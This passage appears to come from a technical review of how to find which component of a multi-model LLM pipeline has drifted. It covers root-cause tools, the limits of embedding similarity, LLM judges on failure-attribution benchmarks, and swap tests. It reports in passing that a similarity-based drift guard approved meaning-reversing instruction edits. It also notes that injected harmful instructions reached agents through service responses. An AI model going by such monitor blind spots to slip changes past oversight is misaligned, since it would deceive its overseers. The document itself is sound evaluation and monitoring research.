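1. A neural network learns to compress the graphs of 1,000 normal requests and reproduce their values.
2. For a faulty request, LLMRCA measures how badly the network reproduces each node's value.
3. It converts each error to a z-score, using the errors on normal requests as the baseline.
4. It applies the rule about anomalous paths and ranks the remaining nodes. It then ranks the components to which they belong.

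Tan and colleagues tested LLMRCA on a question-answering application that retrieves documents, reorders them by relevance and passes the best ones to Llama-3-8B. They injected 42 faults. Of these, 22 affected resources such as processors, 6 the code, and 14 the request's context, including its prompt, documents, models and settings. The next table shows top-1 accuracy.

| Test | LLMRCA | Microservice methods |
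|---|---|---|
| Performance, faulty component, one repeated question | 73.3% | 23.8–42.9% (eight methods) |
| Performance, faulty component, 100 questions | 65.9% | 19.0–33.3% (eight methods) |
| Performance, specific cause, one repeated question | 65.2% | 16.7% and 21.4% (two methods) |
| Performance, specific cause, 100 questions | 61.5% | 11.9% and 19.0% (two methods) |
| Response quality, one repeated question | 92.9% | not tested |
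| Response quality, 100 questions | 91.2% | not tested |

LLMRCA had an advantage in the performance tests because it uses the texts and settings recorded in the spans, and the microservice methods do not. Without this information, its accuracy at finding the component for a repeated question fell from 73.3% to 59.3%. Nezha, the best microservice method, reached only 42.9%, so the extra data explain only part of LLMRCA's lead.

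### What the 92.9% measures

The results for response quality look better than those for performance, but they come from only 14 context faults. The test had 4,200 requests, which matches 300 per fault. The accuracy of 92.86% equals 13/14 to two decimal places, and the published ranking scores fit a pattern in which LLMRCA ranked the true cause first for every request with 13 of the faults and second for every request with the other. If so, the repeated requests add little information, and the result is closer to 13 successes in 14 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 99%.

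All the requests came from one application. Tan and colleagues compared LLMRCA's results on response quality only with reduced versions of LLMRCA. Accuracy fell to 64.3% without the rule about anomalous paths, so the rule was useful for these faults. But the comparison included no microservice method, not even a plain z-score on the same context values, so readers cannot tell how much the graph and the neural network contribute.

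The faults were also drastic:

- replacing Llama-3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B
- replacing the embedding model or the model that reorders the documents
- replacing the whole document collection with one from another dataset
- changing the prompt's request from at most two sentences to 300 words
- cutting the maximum answer length from 256 tokens to between one and three, or reducing the number of documents

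A three-token answer or a document on an unrelated subject is easy to detect. A provider's update might instead leave 99% of the answers unchanged and change how the model handles one type of clause.

Some of these faults may have been visible in the settings alone. LLMRCA's traces record the names of all three models and the temperature. Tan and colleagues list generation parameters among the data for context nodes, and write that contextual data such as "selected models, API parameters" are crucial for diagnosis. They do not explain how a model's name would become a number in the graph, so it is unclear whether the names were used as features. If they were, finding a replaced model would be almost trivial, because the name is the same in all 1,000 training requests and any other name would produce an enormous z-score. An engineer could find the same fault by comparing the names. Names would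 not help with an endpoint like deepseek-chat, where the provider replaced the model and kept the name.

Replacing the embedding model could be easy to detect for a different reason. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the cosine similarities that several embedding models gave to sentence pairs people had rated as very dissimilar. Most models gave these pairs scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but models in the E5 family gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. LLMRCA's embedding fault replaced a model from the BGE family with one from the E5 family. If LLMRCA calculated its similarity scores with the application's own embedding model, the scores would have changed even where the retrieved documents had not.

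The researchers concede that their measures cannot detect factual errors, faulty reasoning or answers that don't suit their context, which are the faults that matter most to the insurer. The 92.9% figure is therefore encouraging evidence for finding a replaced part or a badly wrong setting, but very little evidence for finding an extractor that has become slightly less accurate.

### What embedding similarity misses

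Cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two texts agree. Cao gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". With bge-large-en-v1.5, the embedding model in LLMRCA's test application, this sentence has a similarity of 0.89 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. Averaged over all the models, paraphrases that people rated as nearly equivalent scored higher than negations in 77% of cases. For pairs that people rated as roughly equivalent, the negation scored higher in 52% of cases.

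A harder test gives the model a question, a negated version of it and two documents, one right for each question. In *NSFL* (2026), BGE-Large-v1.5 ranked the right document first for both questions in 25.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. An adjustment that amplifies the difference between the two questions' scores raised the model's score to 50.8%.

Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on matching questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" to one of two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% or 5%. The models averaged 54% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and the best result for any model and number format was 74%. An embedding could therefore easily miss a change in a policy's maximum payout.

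Length makes small changes even harder to detect. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), negation and other alterations changed the embeddings of full-length texts less than those of short sentences. One exclusion is a very small part of a long policy, so omitting it may barely change the embedding.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a use of embeddings that closely resembles the insurer's. A drift guard in a production system compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Even with a threshold chosen on the test data, the guard's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on faithful rewrites) was at most 0.58, where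 chance is 0.5.

For each type of edit, Frias also measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a harmful edit looks less similar to the original than a faithful rewrite does. For deleted constraints, the closest counterpart to an omitted exclusion, the AUC was about chance, at 0.48 and 0.47 on two sets of texts. For edits that weakened "must" to "should", it was 0 and 0.125. These edits changed only one word, so they nearly always looked more similar to the original than faithful rewrites did.

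The same audit contains the best evidence for embeddings. A reversal usually keeps most of the original's words and a paraphrase replaces them, so a naive comparison partly measures wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so their vectors do contain information about the reversal.

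This information is hard to use in practice because the texts in a pipeline do not come in matched pairs. Swapping one of the better models into the guard gave a balanced accuracy of 0.43 on new texts. A rule that also used overlap in wording scored 0.75 on the texts used to develop it and 0.53 on new ones. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten pairs per condition and one annotator.

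Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested the comparison that LLMRCA makes between documents and answer. Sinha first created wrong answers by swapping in the answers to other questions. A combination of embedding similarity and entailment scores, which estimate whether one text follows from another, caught 96% of them without flagging any correct answers. Sinha then used more plausible wrong answers written by ChatGPT. At a threshold that caught about 95% of these, both the combination and embedding similarity alone also flagged every correct answer. LLMRCA's swapped document collection resembles the first test, but a summary that is wrong only about one exclusion is more like the second.

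Further training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic examples significantly improved a model's performance on negation tests with little loss elsewhere. In *MOLDCAST* (2026), Banerjee and Usbeck replace plain similarity with a score for contradiction, arguing that cosine cannot represent contradiction even in principle. Suppose two texts agree with each other and both contradict a third. A measure that puts contradicting texts close together would put both near the third, and therefore near each other, as if they also contradicted each other. On sentences from Wikipedia revisions, their detector ranked contradictions above agreeing sentences three times as often as the previous method.

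A contradiction score would still be unsuitable for detecting omissions. Banerjee and Usbeck designed theirs to treat two texts as contradictory only where both take a position on the same point and the positions differ. The summary "The policy covers water damage to fitted kitchens" doesn't mention floods, so it may not contradict a policy that excludes them.

### Better variables and their costs

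The argument from lossy summaries does not rule out causal tests with better variables. In the worked example, one yes-or-no variable for the clause was enough to show that the decider was not the source of the drift. The insurer can obtain such variables in three main ways.

**Task-specific checks.** A short program can look up which clauses of the policy are exclusions and check whether their numbers appear in the extractor's output. This takes very little computation per claim and gives the same result every time, as long as the output format stays the same. Most of the work is in deciding what to check. If the extractor begins to copy the wrong payment limit, it will still pass a check for exclusions. The insurer can find new things to check by looking for differences in content between wrongly approved claims and correctly refused ones. Since it has stored the full texts, it can calculate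 the new variable for March as well.

**Extracted facts.** A language model can turn each text into a list of fields, such as the exclusions, the payment limit and the date of the damage. This covers more kinds of error and works on free text, but it requires another model call for every text and more data. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so 1,000 claims would average less than one per combination. The insurer would have to use a regression, which assumes something about how the facts combine to affect the decision.

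Some models also invent missing facts. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) tested whether models could detect when a news text gave no casualty count. Mixtral-8x7B detected only 3% of such cases and almost always supplied a number. A model that does this would report an exclusion that the extractor had left out, which would hide the omission. Mixtral is old and current models should do much better, but the insurer should still test its fact extractor on texts with the fact removed.

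Even a fairly accurate variable can mislead. Suppose a check for the clause is right 95% of the time, whether the clause is present or missing, and the decider approves 90% of claims that lack the clause and 10% of those that have it. In March, the check flags 9.5% of claims as missing the clause. Half of these flags are wrong because omissions are rare, so the decider approves 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50% of the flagged claims. In June, the check flags 23% of claims. About 83% of these flags are correct, and the decider approves 76% of the flagged claims. The decider has not changed, but it seems to have become much more lenient towards claims with a missing clause, and with 1,000 claims a month the difference is far too large to be chance.

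The insurer can correct for this by measuring the check's error rates on human-labelled claims, then using those rates and the reported totals to calculate the true approval rates of 10% and 90%. The correction assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to the decider's. This may not hold if the same model performs both tasks, because a badly worded clause could lead to mistakes in both.

**Judge scores.** A judge can read two texts together and notice problems that nobody listed in advance. In Sinha's test with ChatGPT's wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the wrong answers and flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of the correct answers at the same catch rate. Newer judges may catch more, but a judge that misses a third of the omissions would leave much of the change unexplained, and the decider would again appear to have drifted.

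An overall score also doesn't show which faults lowered it. If a judge gives a summary 7 out of 10, the missing points could be for an omitted exclusion or for clumsy wording, and only the omission affects the decision. Separate questions about specific facts avoid this problem. The wording of the questions also matters. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, also compares judges that check the images. For six instruction-tuned judges, agreement with the reference answers was 7.8 to 18.8 points lower when the questions were negative. Although those judges assessed images, it seems prudent to ask whether a summary mentions the exclusion instead of whether it fails to mention it.

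The judge also needs the right text for comparison. If it compares the summary only with the extracted clauses, it will correctly find that they agree. To detect the omission, it has to compare the extractor's output with the full policy, which makes each call longer and more expensive. Banerjee and Usbeck cite a measurement in which a model that reads each pair of texts jointly was at least 200 times slower than comparing stored embeddings. That would be too slow for a search through millions of documents, but the insurer has only three links to check per claim, so it could probably judge a sample every month. It would also have to keep the judge's version fixed, or the variable itself could drift.

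Whichever variables the insurer chooses, a causal test gives stronger evidence when the decider's apparent change disappears than when it remains. If the change disappears once the test accounts for the exclusion clause, the insurer has good reason to suspect that the decider inherited it, although two opposite changes could also cancel out. If it remains, the decider may have drifted, or its input may have changed in a way that none of the variables records.

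## Asking a language model to find the fault in a trace

A language model acting as a judge can read the texts that pass between components, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to turn into variables. The judge receives the task and the record of a failed run, names the component responsible and the step where it went wrong, and usually gives a reason. In the trace of the flooded-kitchen claim, a judge could detect that clause 6.2 was in the extractor's input but missing from its output, even if the insurer had never written a check for exclusions.

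Most research on this approach is about teams of agents, which are models that take turns, exchange messages and use tools. Each agent corresponds to a component of a pipeline but may act many times in one run.

### Three basic procedures

The researchers who created the benchmark Who&When tested three ways of presenting a log to the judge:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step in a single answer.
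- **Step by step.** The judge reads the first step, then the first two, and so on. It stops as soon as it considers the latest step to be the decisive error.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, and the program keeps halving that part until one step is left.

A judge that reads the whole log has to find one step in a long text. Reading step by step makes each question smaller, but leaves out the later steps that would show whether another agent corrected the mistake. Binary search needs only about six answers for a log of 50 steps, but one wrong answer permanently excludes the faulty step. All three procedures take little time and few tokens. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run takes about 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for reading all at once, 61 seconds and 9,000 tokens for step by step, and 25 seconds and 12,000 tokens for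 binary search.

### Following the information

A failed run often contains several steps that look wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which agents had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12, WebSurfer, the agent that browses the web, retrieved a ranking that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. When another agent, Assistant, compared the two rankings at step 16, it left out *Demon Slayer* and counted the film below it instead. The final answer at step 19, five instead of six, only repeated this mistake. A judge that follows the information through these steps and compares each step with what it received can see that the error began at step 16.

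Structured methods have a language model draw such arrows before it looks for the error. CHIEF builds a graph with several levels of detail and uses it to rank the candidate errors. FALAT narrows down the candidates, then analyses how errors spread from them. DCFA draws an arrow only if a model judges from the text that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one.

It is unclear how much these inferred arrows help. DeFA found the right step less often when its developers removed the arrows that show how errors spread. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find faults, using a graph that connects each step to the next. But when they replaced these connections with arrows inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, step accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on coding and mathematics runs. The inferred arrows may have been too numerous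 or partly wrong. An insurer that records an identifier for every piece of text does not have to infer the arrows.

### EMFA, stage by stage

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, introduce a structured method called EMFA. Applied to the flooded-kitchen claim, it would work as follows:

1. **Find where the failure shows.** A model lists the requirements for success, using only the task, so that the failed run cannot influence them. Here, the decision has to respect every clause of the policy. EMFA then searches the last five steps for the latest one that answers the task, which is the decider's approval.
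2. **Turn the log into a graph.** EMFA divides the run into subtasks and draws an arrow from each step that produced information to each step that used it. This gives extractor → summariser → decider.
3. **Trace the error.** EMFA follows the arrows back from the approval to collect the steps that contributed to it. A model then reads these steps in their original order and notes where a deviation starts, spreads, changes or disappears. The extractor introduces the omission, the summariser passes it on, and the decider's approval makes it visible. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work.
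4. **Draw up a shortlist.** The graph and the loops each contribute at most two candidates. A later wrong step qualifies only if it adds an error, substantially changes an earlier one or makes an important decision of its own.
5. **Imagine the repairs.** For each candidate, a model judges whether a minimal correction would have made the run succeed. If several corrections would, EMFA prefers the step that introduced the error to those that passed it on.

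EMFA should therefore attribute the failure to the extractor, but it never runs the repaired pipeline. The decider wrongly approves 10% of claims even when the summary mentions the exclusion, so restoring clause 6.2 would fail to prevent about one wrong approval in ten. A judge can hardly identify these claims from the text. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to the whole approach for a related reason. They argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred in the same run.

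### Results on Who&When

Who&When consists of 184 failed runs. CaptainAgent produced the 126 runs in the algorithm-generated subset, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs, the hand-crafted subset, come mainly from Magentic-One and average about 52 steps. The tasks require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Human experts labelled the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure, and discussed the cases over several rounds until they agreed.

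The next table shows the percentage of correct answers that Liao and colleagues report. ECHO combines several analyses of the same log, and SDBL narrows the search to a range of steps before choosing one. AgenTracer and GraphTracer are models trained specifically to attribute failures.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
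| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| ECHO | 67.9 | 26.8 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| SDBL | 68.5 | 27.8 | 63.5 | 39.7 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| GraphTracer | 69.7 | 28.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| FALAT | 73.0 | 29.1 | 59.7 | 38.0 |
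| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the shorter runs, all three basic procedures found the right step less often than random choice would. Reading the whole log at once was much better at naming the agent. The structured methods are clearly better than the basic ones, but their ranking is uncertain. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-crafted runs is two runs out of 58, and EMFA's own score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Liao and colleagues also took some of the competing scores from the original papers, because these were higher than the scores they got when they reproduced the methods.

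The graph accounts for much of EMFA's success. Without the candidates from the graph, its step accuracy fell to 1.7% on the hand-crafted runs and 13.5% on the algorithm-generated ones. Without the candidates from loops, step accuracy fell to 31.0% and 33.3%, respectively.

Each model in the insurer's pipeline normally acts once, so identifying the model at fault also identifies the step. The agent scores may therefore be a better guide than the step scores, although picking one of the three models at random would be right a third of the time.

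### Do newer judges do better?

The table gives EMFA's scores with GPT-4o. EMFA was less accurate with newer open-weight models, possibly because its instructions happen to suit GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, it found 25–29% of the faulty steps on the hand-crafted runs and about 40% on the others.

A newer model with a basic procedure isn't enough either. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the whole log at once, it found the faulty step in 15.9% of the algorithm-generated runs and 3.4% of the hand-crafted ones. With DCFA, it reached 47.6% and 24.1%. But DCFA uses the correct answer to the task, which an insurer does not have for a live claim.

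DeFA, published in October 2026, has the highest scores. Deng and colleagues tested three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on both subsets together. The models found 15–18% of the faulty steps when they read the whole trace at once, and 49–53% with DeFA. EMFA's results with GPT-4o would come to about 45% across both subsets, but a direct comparison is unreliable because the judge models differ.

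A small trained model can also help a larger one. ASCon, which has fewer than 10 million parameters, found 63% of faulty steps in new runs from the benchmark it was trained on but only 20% on Who&When, so an insurer could not expect it to work on an unfamiliar pipeline. Still, when Jiang and colleagues added its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input, the larger model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%.

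None of the papers on EMFA, DCFA, DeFA or ASCon reports results for the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Labels made by injecting errors

Low scores on Who&When can result from doubtful labels as well as bad judges, since its logs mainly record outputs. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run unchanged up to a chosen step, insert one error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the runs that then fail. The inserted error is the label, so nobody has to guess the cause. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, covers text, images and video, and distinguishes 18 types of error.

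The same judges did far better on these runs. Deng and colleagues used 300 of the text runs, and the three models found 68–72% of the faulty steps when they read each run all at once. DeFA raised this to 76–80%. The scores could be higher because this benchmark's labels are more reliable and some of its runs have more than one accepted answer. An inserted error may also be easier to spot than a natural one, because it interrupts a run that was going well.

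The labels in the original Who&When may be part of the problem. When the judges read the whole trace at once, they named the exact step in 15–18% of runs but came within one step of it in 46–47%, which means many of their answers were off by exactly one step. In some of these cases, it may be debatable whether to blame an instruction or the step that carried it out.

Even an inserted error may not be the cause of a failure, because the agents continue with some randomness after it and may fail because of a new mistake. Continuing several times from the same point without the error would show how often this happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that no measurement has been published of how faithfully Who&When Pro's replays reproduce the original runs.

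### Whether a failure has one culprit

Exact step accuracy makes sense only if there is one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* with a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. They also wrote why, and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours.

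Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed the remaining 56.1%. One source of disagreement is the agents' choice of strategy. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the step where they started with code, while an expert who finds starting with code acceptable will look for a later mistake.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause. The 56.1% is a share of blamed steps, not of runs, and the experts could mark any number of steps. Two experts might therefore agree on the worst mistake and differ only on how many minor ones to include.

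In and colleagues then asked several models to read each run three times and ranked the steps by how often a model blamed them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and gives the top places more weight. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 on the runs from Magentic-One and 0.79 on the shorter ones from CaptainAgent, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Asking three different models once each generally worked better than asking one model three times. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by requiring a single answer. This is plausible for the shorter runs, but 0.44 on the longer ones is still well below a perfect match.

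Sometimes no single correction would fix the run. Suppose the extractor drops the flood exclusion and the decider overlooks that the policy had expired. Correcting either error is enough if either fact alone justifies denying the claim. But if the correct result is a partial payment that depends on both facts, correcting only one error still gives the wrong amount. When no single correction is enough, Wang and colleagues extend the definition of the decisive error to mean the one whose correction improves the outcome most. In one of their examples, the agents had to find the missing character in a line of code. WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and Assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA estimated that correcting step 12 would help most and attributed the failure to Assistant, which matches the benchmark's label.

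The answer also depends on the rule for assigning fault. Chen and colleagues used a rule that assigns fault to a missed check, so it can point to the insurer's checker when only the extractor has changed.

The decisive-error rule can also mislead in the opposite case. Suppose the extractor misses 20 exclusions per 100 claims in both months, and every omission that gets past the checker leads to a wrong approval. The checker catches 12 of the 20 in March but only 4 in June, so wrong approvals rise from 8 to 16. Correcting the extractor's output would have prevented them all, so the rule attributes 8 failures to the extractor in March and 16 in June, although only the checker has drifted.

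### Comparing verdicts before and after the change

Who&When, Who&When Pro and MP-Bench test whether a judge can explain single failures. The judge is given no runs from when the system worked well, so it cannot determine whether a mistake is new.

A few methods do learn from healthy runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a fault finder on 103 successful runs of an agent and tests it on failed ones. The fault finder learns what successful runs look like, but the runs in March also included failures. A mistake that was already common in March is not evidence of drift.

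The insurer could instead have one judge read failed runs from both months and compare how often it attributes the failure to each component. None of the benchmarks above tests this use, so what follows is reasoning, not an established result. The judge's version and instructions have to stay the same, and the judge should read the runs in random order without their dates.

The insurer should count verdicts per 100 claims, because a component's share of the blame can be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services delivered the harmful instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they were also the route of attack in 84.6% of the tasks studied, so their high share of the successes doesn't show that they are especially dangerous. After adjusting for other differences between the tasks, the researchers could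 not tell whether this route was more or less effective than the alternative.

Let E<sub>k</sub> be the number of failures per 100 claims that component k really causes, and P(c | k) the probability that the judge blames component c for such a failure. The judge then blames c this many times per 100 claims:

R<sub>c</sub> = Σ P(c | k) × E<sub>k</sub>, summed over all components k.

If the probabilities P(c | k) are the same in both months, the change in verdicts is

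ΔR<sub>c</sub> = Σ P(c | k) × ΔE<sub>k</sub>.

Failures whose number has not changed do not affect the difference, even if the judge always attributes them to the wrong component. For example, if an error in the claims database causes 3 failures per 100 claims in each month and the judge attributes them all to the decider, this adds 3 to the decider's count in both months and does not change the difference.

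Judges have a known bias towards blaming late steps, and it does not cancel for failures that have become more common. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLocate, in which three further model calls review the judge's answer and vote on it. The votes then serve as training data for the judge. With a small Qwen model, this raised accuracy at identifying the responsible agent from 31% to 69% on a test set of algorithm-generated runs. But AgentLocate and the methods compared with it still often blamed the wrong agent, typically one that verifies or retrieves information late in a run. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is where earlier mistakes first become visible.

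The next table applies such a bias to the original insurance example, in which only the extractor has drifted. The judge names the decider as the source of 40% of the failures that the extractor causes. All figures are per 100 claims with an exclusion clause.

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by the extractor | 4.5 | 18.0 | +13.5 |
| Failures caused by the decider | 9.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 |
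| Verdicts against the extractor | 2.7 | 10.8 | +8.1 |
| Verdicts against the decider | 11.3 | 15.2 | +3.9 |

If the insurer looked only at June, it would suspect the decider, which receives the most blame. The comparison points to the extractor, whose count has risen more. But the decider's count has also risen, even though the decider has not changed and causes slightly fewer failures. If the judge were more biased and blamed the decider for 60% of the extractor's failures, the decider's count would rise by 6.6 and the extractor's by only 5.4, so the comparison would wrongly point to the decider.

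If the judge's bias depends on the content, its verdicts can change from one month to the next even when no component has changed. Xia and colleagues found that the tendency to blame late agents was stronger in longer runs. Suppose the extractor causes 10 failures per 100 claims and the decider 4, in both months. The judge wrongly blames the decider for 20% of the extractor's failures on short policies and 60% on long ones. If the share of the extractor's failures that involve long policies rises from 20% to 80%, the share wrongly blamed on the decider rises from 28% to 52%. Verdicts against the decider then rise from 6.8 to 9.2 per 100 claims, and those against the extractor fall from 7.2 to 4.8.

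The insurer can remove this effect by comparing policies of similar length. Other influences are harder to spot. If a new version of the summariser writes more fluently, the judge may miss omissions that it would have caught in March, and the insurer may not think to sort the runs by fluency.

If people label a random sample of failures from each month, the insurer can estimate P(c | k) separately for March and June and correct the counts. In the table, the judge attributes 60% of the extractor's failures to the extractor, so dividing 2.7 and 10.8 by 0.6 gives the true figures of 4.5 and 18. The sample must be large enough to estimate these rates well, and the labellers need a rule about missed checks.

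It may be better to have the judge read a random sample of all runs, including successful ones, and decide whether each component handled its own input correctly, rather than ask it which component caused a failure. In the insurance example, an accurate judge would find that the extractor's error rate rose from 5% to 20% while the decider's stayed at 10% on complete summaries. In the example with the checker, it would find that the extractor still missed 20% of exclusions, while the checker's catch rate had fallen from 60% to 20%. These rates are closer to the definition of drift because they describe what a component does with a given input, though a shift in the mix of inputs can still change them.

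## Re-running the pipeline with one part changed

Counting each component's errors can show which one has become worse, but not how many wrong approvals the insurer would prevent by restoring that component's old version. A swap test measures this directly by running the same claims through the pipeline with the component's March and June versions and comparing the final decisions.

### The swap test

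To test the extractor, the insurer would proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of stored claims from before the error rate rose, and another from after it.
2. Run all of them through the complete June pipeline again. These runs are the control group.
3. Run the same claims with the March extractor, including its old prompt and settings. June's summariser and decider process whatever it returns.
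4. Have one fixed version of the judge score all the decisions, without information about which extractor was used.
5. Subtract one error rate from the other and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The insurer can then test the other two models. The summariser's test starts from the clauses the extractor returned in the control group, and the decider's test starts from the control group's summaries, so the earlier models don't have to run again.

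Wrong approvals rose from 14 to 26 per 100 claims. The table shows the rate that the extractor's test would give under each of three explanations for the rise. The test uses June's summariser and decider in every case.

| Claims and extractor | Only the extractor changed | Only the decider changed | Only the mix of policies changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June claims, June extractor | 26 | 26 | 26 |
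| June claims, March extractor | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| March claims, June extractor | 26 | 26 | 14 |
| March claims, March extractor | 14 | 26 | 14 |

The control group has to be a new run. If the insurer compared the March extractor's new results with the decisions recorded in June, any other change since June would look like an effect of the swap. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on a design platform, which replaced its default models halfway through the experiment. In the untreated group, the rate of server errors fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, and the share of tasks that finished within a minute rose from 47% to 53%. The paper does not attribute these changes to the new models, because traffic and the season had changed too. The insurer can avoid this problem by running both groups over the same days, in mixed order.

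The sample must also include claims that the pipeline decided correctly. Suppose the insurer re-runs only June's 26 wrong approvals, and the extractor repeats its omissions while the decider makes a new decision on each claim. The unchanged June pipeline would approve only about 17 of them again, so any replacement part would seem to have fixed the other nine.

Everything downstream of the changed part has to run again. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe cut-point replay, in which some calls return their recorded outputs and the rest run with new code. They tested it on six recorded incidents, such as a refund of the wrong amount and a deleted production file. When the tool that had caused the damage ran again, the test failed with the faulty code and passed with the corrected code in all six cases. When every call returned its recorded output, the test failed with both versions,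 because the corrected tool never ran. An insurer that restored the March extractor but reused June's recorded decisions would make the same mistake and find no difference between the extractors.

### How many claims the test needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of claims in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

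where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates. To tell 14% from 26%, the insurer needs about 170 claims per group. To tell 14% from 16%, it needs about 5,000, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

With 170 claims per group, the insurer might find 44 wrong approvals with the June extractor and 24 with the March one. The difference is 11.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 20.2. The extractor very probably contributed to the rise, but its share could be anywhere from little more than a quarter to all of it.

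The formula treats the groups as separate samples of claims, but the swap test runs the same claims twice. Comparing the two results for each claim cancels out much of the variation between claims, so the test needs fewer claims. Suppose the June extractor misses every clause that the March version missed, plus some others. If the decider always gives the same answer to the same summary, about 60 claims are enough to detect the 12-point difference. If it makes an independent decision on each run, the insurer needs about 140.

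### When the provider has retired the old version

If the insurer can no longer run the March extractor, it can use the extractor's stored outputs for March's claims instead. It gives June's summariser and decider first the stored clauses, then the clauses that the June extractor returns for the same claims, and compares the decisions. This gives the last two rows of the table. The first two rows require running the March extractor, so without it the insurer can't find out how it would have handled a type of policy that first appeared in June.

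The insurer could have people write the correct list of clauses for June's claims by hand, then run the rest of the pipeline on that list. If only the extractor has changed, wrong approvals would fall from 26 to 10 per 100, which is lower than in March because the March extractor also missed some exclusions. If only the decider has changed, they would fall only to about 23. But wrong approvals would also fall to 10 per 100 if the mix of policies had changed, so this test shows where better text would prevent errors but not whether the extractor has drifted.

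The insurer could also use a substitute for the retired model, such as the same open weights on a different host or the nearest dated version. It should first check that the substitute misses about 5% of the exclusions in March's stored inputs. Even then, the substitute may differ from the retired model on other kinds of claim.

The insurer can also hold an intermediate text fixed and change only the model that reads it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tested this with programs that choose which parts of a screenshot a model sees before it clicks. They then replaced the model and gave the new one the views that the old one had selected. This takes one request per task, whereas rerunning the whole program takes two to four.

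In 71–89% of tasks, the new model's click from the stored views matched both its own click without the program and the old model's click. On those tasks, the stored-view test was nearly unbiased on average across the programs. It underestimated the new model mainly where none of the old model's close-up views contained the target, as happened in 4–18% of tasks. The insurer would face the same problem if June's decider read March's summaries, because that decider can't take account of an exclusion that March's extractor left out. None of the programs clearly switched from helpful to harmful when the model changed, so the study can't show whether the test would detect such a reversal.

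### Redrawing one step

A swap test compares versions across many claims. Several newer methods instead re-run a single failed case to find the step responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, models each step as a random draw from the distribution P(action | state), where the state includes the instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages. The program keeps the steps before a chosen point, changes something there, and runs the agent forward many times. It offers five interventions:

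- draw a new action from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history that the model reads
- use a different model from this step onward

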